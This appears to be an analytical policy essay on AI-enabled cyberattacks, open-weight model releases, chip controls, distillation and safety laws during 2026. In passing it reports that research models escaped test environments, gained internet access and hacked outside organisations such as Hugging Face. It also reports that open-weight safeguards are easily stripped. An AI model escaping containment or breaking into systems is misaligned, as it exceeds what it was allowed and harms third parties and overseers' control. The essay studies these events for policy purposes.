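In April, several well-known commentators thought that a leak or an open release would be terrible. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Anthropic also warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

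Lambert disagreed within days in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, noting that people had issued similar warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4. He also thought few attackers could afford to run such a model. He guessed that it might have about 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day. He wrote that Mythos would make the best attackers better but would not give every teenager the means to cause catastrophic harm.

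Lambert said he didn't know, among other things, how much of the world's important software people could repair during a few months of private access. He also called it "a total blessing" that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 18 months. His case for tolerating open-weight models therefore relied partly on the hacking capability being scarce for a time. He expected that scarcity to last, and had forecast in *Interconnects* that no open-weight Mythos would appear that year.

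GLM-5.3 weakened the argument from cost because it has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. In August, Lambert accepted that models with these abilities were getting smaller and easier to modify.

But the predicted disaster didn't follow either. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's parameters, Lambert wrote that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. Even Wiblin had become less sure, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

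### Black October

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded on 30 September that AI was measurably changing how quickly people found and exploited flaws. The next month had so many serious disclosures and attacks that some security experts called it Black October. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described AI as playing a significant part in many of these disclosures and attacks.

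Several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a vast number of websites. One of the flaws could let an attacker take over the computer behind a website. The people involved agreed to distribute a fix before announcing anything. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *The Hackening* that this embargo broke more than six hours before it was due to end.

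Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship repaired versions early, said his team had learned on a Friday only that something was coming in PHP. The team found the flaw on its own that night. Because a capable team with AI tools could find the flaw within hours of a vague warning, an embargo now has to be very short or include very few people. Lorenc and the maintainers who wanted to wait were presumably all trying to protect users, but the person most inclined to act decided for everybody, as in the unilateralist's curse.

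Criminals also used AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates of a ransomware operation who targeted an estimated 62 organisations and had AI systems carry out parts of their break-ins, with a person approving the steps. In other cases the companies' own AI agents did the hacking. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, cited an expert who wanted companies to face criminal charges when their AI hacks somebody.

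It's hard to say how much of this came from the spread of open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol is closed, and Lambert guessed that closed models were finding most of the new flaws, though he was very unsure. Many of October's headlines also concerned flaws that researchers had reported before criminals used them, which can be a sign that defenders are using their head start.

### Lambert's reconsideration

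Lambert revisited his claim in *Interconnects* on 30 October, under the title "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" He largely stood by it but was nervous, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse.

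Lambert stayed fairly calm, more because of how attackers work than because of the models. An attacker with an exploit still has to get it to a victim and profit from the result. Most criminal groups have a routine that works and little reason to abandon it. He quoted a comparison to bakeries, which don't start making dog food because there is a shortage of it. He also expected well-funded companies to adopt open-weight models faster than attackers would.

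These are good reasons to doubt that a capability turns into harm as soon as it spreads. Earlier evidence supports them. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, security consultant Jason Baker said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good.

An open-weight Mythos might still have been too dangerous in April. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent nearly five months finding and fixing flaws with better tools. An April release would have given attackers the same tool before that work began. If the summer was calm partly because Anthropic had withheld its model, the calm doesn't show that withholding it was unnecessary.

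The lack of an obvious catastrophe is also weak evidence about how people use downloaded models, because the developer has no record of that use. On 14 November Lambert wrote that there had been no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model, but that one would eventually happen. However, people might not know which model an attacker had used. Smaller attacks had already happened. In August the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

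By late autumn the evidence supported Lambert's "acceleration" more than the worst predictions of April, but it covered only a few months, and attackers were still learning to use the tools.

### Did the norm spread with the capability?

Z.ai did much of what Anthropic had done in April. It acknowledged the danger, gave defenders access first and delayed the wider release. It also launched a public site listing more than 2,400 flaws found by its models, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The company had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a safety framework by late 2025, so its conduct in August was better than the lack of a framework suggested.

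Part of the reason may be that Z.ai now has more to lose. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, which had grown to about $65 billion by July. Lambert thought this exposed the company to pressures that would make it careful. Publishing a list of repaired flaws is also good advertising for a model that finds them, as the rocketeers' safety code helped companies that sold factory-made motors.

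But Z.ai adopted only part of the norm. During the two-week delay, subscribers to its coding service could already use GLM-5.3, so the company was withholding the parameters more than the capability. Z.ai screened requests and monitored the model's reasoning on its own computers, but admitted that it would lose control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once they could download it. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages and eventually published it, but over nine months.

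Tests of GLM-5.2 show that little protection remains after such a release. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, but none of the ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's safeguards in place for these tests, but anyone running it privately can remove them. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its own tests of open-weight models. Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards.

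Strict refusals also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the American models it tried refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, arguing that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Both points are fair, but the hospital's slowness is harder to fix by publishing another model.

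Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer automatic blocks, to help defenders without giving up control. The system resembles the certificates that let experienced rocketeers buy larger motors. It can continue however many rivals have the same capability, because it does not depend on secrecy. But it can no longer stop a determined attacker from using another model that is nearly as good.

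Lambert doubted in August that one company's precautions would matter much when another could publish a similar model without them. More companies are now able to do this. On 2 December, he estimated in *Interconnects* that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models in general ability, compared with the usual eight or nine months for American open-weight models. He was pleased because he wants American companies to compete with Chinese ones. He also thought that a single cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead the US government to cut off access to all of them.

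## Agreements, laws and chip controls, September 2025 to December 2026

Between September 2025 and December 2026, governments and companies tried three ways to maintain safety norms. Governments tried to keep the number of developers with a capability low, which would make sense if norms last only while few have it. They also tried to supply by law some of the outside support that norms may depend on. The leading developers tried to agree on limits among themselves while they had few rivals.

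### Renting chips in other countries

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out this history.

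A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

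Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

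"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. At that speed, 760 of them would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's strictest rules for AI models usually begin. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Lambert had guessed that a model as large as Mythos Preview would need about 100 H100s, so a data centre could run seven copies within the limit. The rule is therefore much better at slowing the training of new models than at preventing the use of existing ones.

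The rule also removed the export classification for model parameters that the previous administration created in January 2025 and the government never enforced. American export policy now relies mainly on restricting hardware, which is easier to control than model parameters because chips can't be copied by downloading them.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer with fewer chips can avoid some of the work by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had generated over 16 million exchanges. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, so individual accounts may not have stood out.

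Anthropic argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It later accused Z.ai of copying the hacking abilities of leading American models. Anthropic sells the product that was being copied, so it would have had a reason to stop the copying even if it posed no danger.

Copiers most want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, describes an experiment in which a model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in a standard programming test, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but a model trained only on summaries is still capable at programming.

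Anthropic began blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and limiting what suspicious accounts could do. It also stopped new customers from editing the conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning, although it acknowledged that such edits have legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that copiers were collecting 90% to 99% less data.

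Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue, because the copiers had been paying customers. It also warned that the copiers would move to other developers' models if those had weaker protection. Companies that screen DNA orders have the same problem, because their customers can move to cheaper rivals. But Anthropic's defences protect its lead, whereas a company that screens DNA orders gains much less from turning a customer away.

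The US government has mostly threatened action over copying rather than taken it. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese laboratories that built models on "theft". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over copying. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to sanction foreign copiers. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a milder proposal from October.

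### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The Chinese laboratories seem to be slowing down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Z.ai did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned, partly because defences against copying had improved. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives an even bleaker account of the laboratories' prospects.

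Suppose that an open-weight model is five months behind the best closed one on the day it comes out, and that closed models keep improving steadily. The gap grows until the next release, so on average it is

lag at release + half the time between releases

which is 8 months if the developer releases a model every six months and 11 if it does so once a year. Doubling the wait would thus add about three months to the average gap. It would add less if another company released a model in between, and more if the lag at release grew too.

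The report about Z.ai appeared only a week after the chip rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused the delay in November. Z.ai also found a partial substitute for chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says performs like models three or four times the size. Laboratories that lose chips have a strong reason to find methods that need less computing power, and other developers can then use those methods.

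Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions for large-scale fraud. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it, because Chinese laboratories also do their own serious research. He argues that nobody could enforce a general ban on distillation, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks that if American developers could somehow make models that nobody could distil, this would protect two or three of them and harm everyone else.

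That objection applies to deliberate scarcity in general, since the companies that would keep the capability are among those asking for controls. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic wanted tighter export restrictions. Scarcity could also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Anthropic's special access for security professionals partly addresses this problem, but Anthropic still decides who counts as a defender.

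If a norm depends on few developers having a capability, chip controls might prolong it by a few months per model, based on the figures above. They would do little to reduce rivalry among the leading American companies, which helped end Anthropic's promise to pause.

### California, New York and the European Union

Three laws now turn some of the companies' promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and the state then amended it to resemble California's law. The EU's AI Act is older and broader, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives developers of general-purpose models one way to show that they comply with it.

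| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
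| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

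SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking the framework that the developer wrote for itself, which no earlier arrangement for AI companies had done. But the developer may weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

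Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law required it to keep the policy's promise to pause. Anthropic had already published a separate document to comply with the California law and described the older policy as voluntary. Any company can likewise use a voluntary policy for promises it does not want a court to enforce. SB 53 thus makes companies more likely to keep the promises in their compliance documents, but it sets no minimum for what they must promise.

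European law goes further because the AI Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk, whatever changes they make to their own frameworks. Companies that sign the code also agree not to proceed with a model whose systemic risk they judge unacceptable. They choose their own criteria, as they did after the Seoul summit, but the European Commission can now question what they decide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

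The fines also differ greatly in size. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year has a 10% chance of getting caught in a breach. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of that revenue, so the expected penalty is $100,000. In Europe the largest fine is $1.5 billion, so the expected penalty is $150 million. Delaying a model would almost certainly cost more than $100,000, so the California fine alone is no reason to comply. The damage to the company's reputation might be, since breaking a law looks worse than missing a voluntary target.

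### Open-weight developers abroad

A company can release a capable open-weight model without reaching these thresholds. Engineers usually estimate the computing needed for a model's main training as

6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or part of one. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. Zhou reports that Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each query. Such a model would reach the European threshold only after training on about 72 trillion tokens, and the American one after about 725 trillion. For comparison, Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Later rounds of training count as well and have been growing, but a developer could still be well below 10²⁶ operations.

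The revenue test excludes others. Z.ai's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan, less than a tenth of the $500 million threshold in the American laws, though its revenue has probably grown a lot since. Even if a Chinese company passed both tests, an American state would struggle to collect a fine if the company did no business there.

The AI Act applies to developers outside the EU that offer a model there, and they must appoint a representative in the EU. The exemptions for free and open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. If a model like GLM-5.3 counts as having systemic risk, the Commission could therefore fine its developer or order it to withdraw the model, but people who had already downloaded the parameters would keep them. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the change took more than a third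 of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

Pressure through customers may affect these developers more than fines do. Zhou describes a proposed section of the annual US defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or models substantially derived from them. A separate bill would apply to the whole federal government and to software that contractors build on such models. Neither was law by mid-October. Both would use government purchases as leverage, as research grants were used with the biologists, but this would give the government no leverage over criminals who download a model and have no federal contracts.

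Most of these laws also regulate unreleased models less. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past the company's controls and hacked Hugging Face, and Hansen notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into outside organisations. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

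### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after SB 53 became law, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised safety controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

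The accord set no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a government task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

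These promises are easier to check than most from 2023, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for the audit and no set consequence for a bad report. Nuclear plant inspectors, by contrast, had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

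Six signatories are few enough to watch one another, which should help compliance. Coverage is much poorer, since the signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any of the Chinese companies that publish models close to the frontier. An agreement among the leaders can cover nearly every developer that has the newest capability but still miss almost all of those that will gain it within a year.

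### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A larger pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

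OpenAI then began running its most advanced training without live internet access. Its strongest models now continually test whether they could escape, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe, and reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release.

OpenAI's pause was real restraint, since idle chips cost money and its rivals kept working. But the number of capable developers was the same on 20 September as it had been a week earlier. OpenAI's own systems had failed, and an escaped model could harm its maker before anyone else. The pause lasted 11 days, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for six months while a competitor caught up.

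### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

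A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on up to N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each 20% has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is a single number, which would make it easier for rivals to verify a deal than if they had to argue over dozens of tests.

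Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also thought it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That seems right, because a model can become much better at finishing tasks without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the limit would put its effort into the kind of training that the limit does not count, which is also the kind that OpenAI's August pause concerned.

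The exchange shows one advantage of having few leading developers. Within four days, one company made a proposal and its closest rival answered with data. That would be hard to arrange among several hundred developers.

But no agreement existed by early December, and one between two companies would cover only part of the frontier. If both stopped at a limit for a year, at least one developer outside the agreement would probably reach that limit before the year ended, because open-weight models are four to seven months behind. The two companies would then have to bring that developer into the agreement, raise the limit or fall behind. The agreement would last longer if chip controls slowed the other developers, so people who want a pause also have a reason to want scarcity.

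### Stronger models that remain unreleased

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they sell. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, because the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

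Apparently only two companies have been reported to have such models, and both are withholding them, though either could earn a great deal by selling access. This could be evidence that safety norms hold while few developers have the capability. If a competitor were already selling an equally strong model, the pressure to release would be much greater, and withholding would protect the public less.

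The simpler explanation is that the models don't yet behave well enough to sell. A company that releases a model it cannot control risks lawsuits, lost customers and the kind of government order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Withholding such a model is partly ordinary caution about a faulty product. The company also gives up less than it seems to, because it can still use the model for its own research, which may be the model's most valuable use. Withholding is therefore a weaker form of restraint than the biologists' moratorium, under which nobody did the experiments.

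Both explanations can be partly true, since a lead gives a company time to fix a faulty product. If scarcity was sustaining the restraint, one would expect the companies to release their models soon after a rival sells an equally strong one, even with the faults unrepaired, whereas if the faults were the reason, one would expect them to keep waiting. By early December nobody had released such a rival model. Even when somebody does, outsiders may find it hard to tell which explanation is right, because a company that releases its model the following week could say that it had just finished the repairs.
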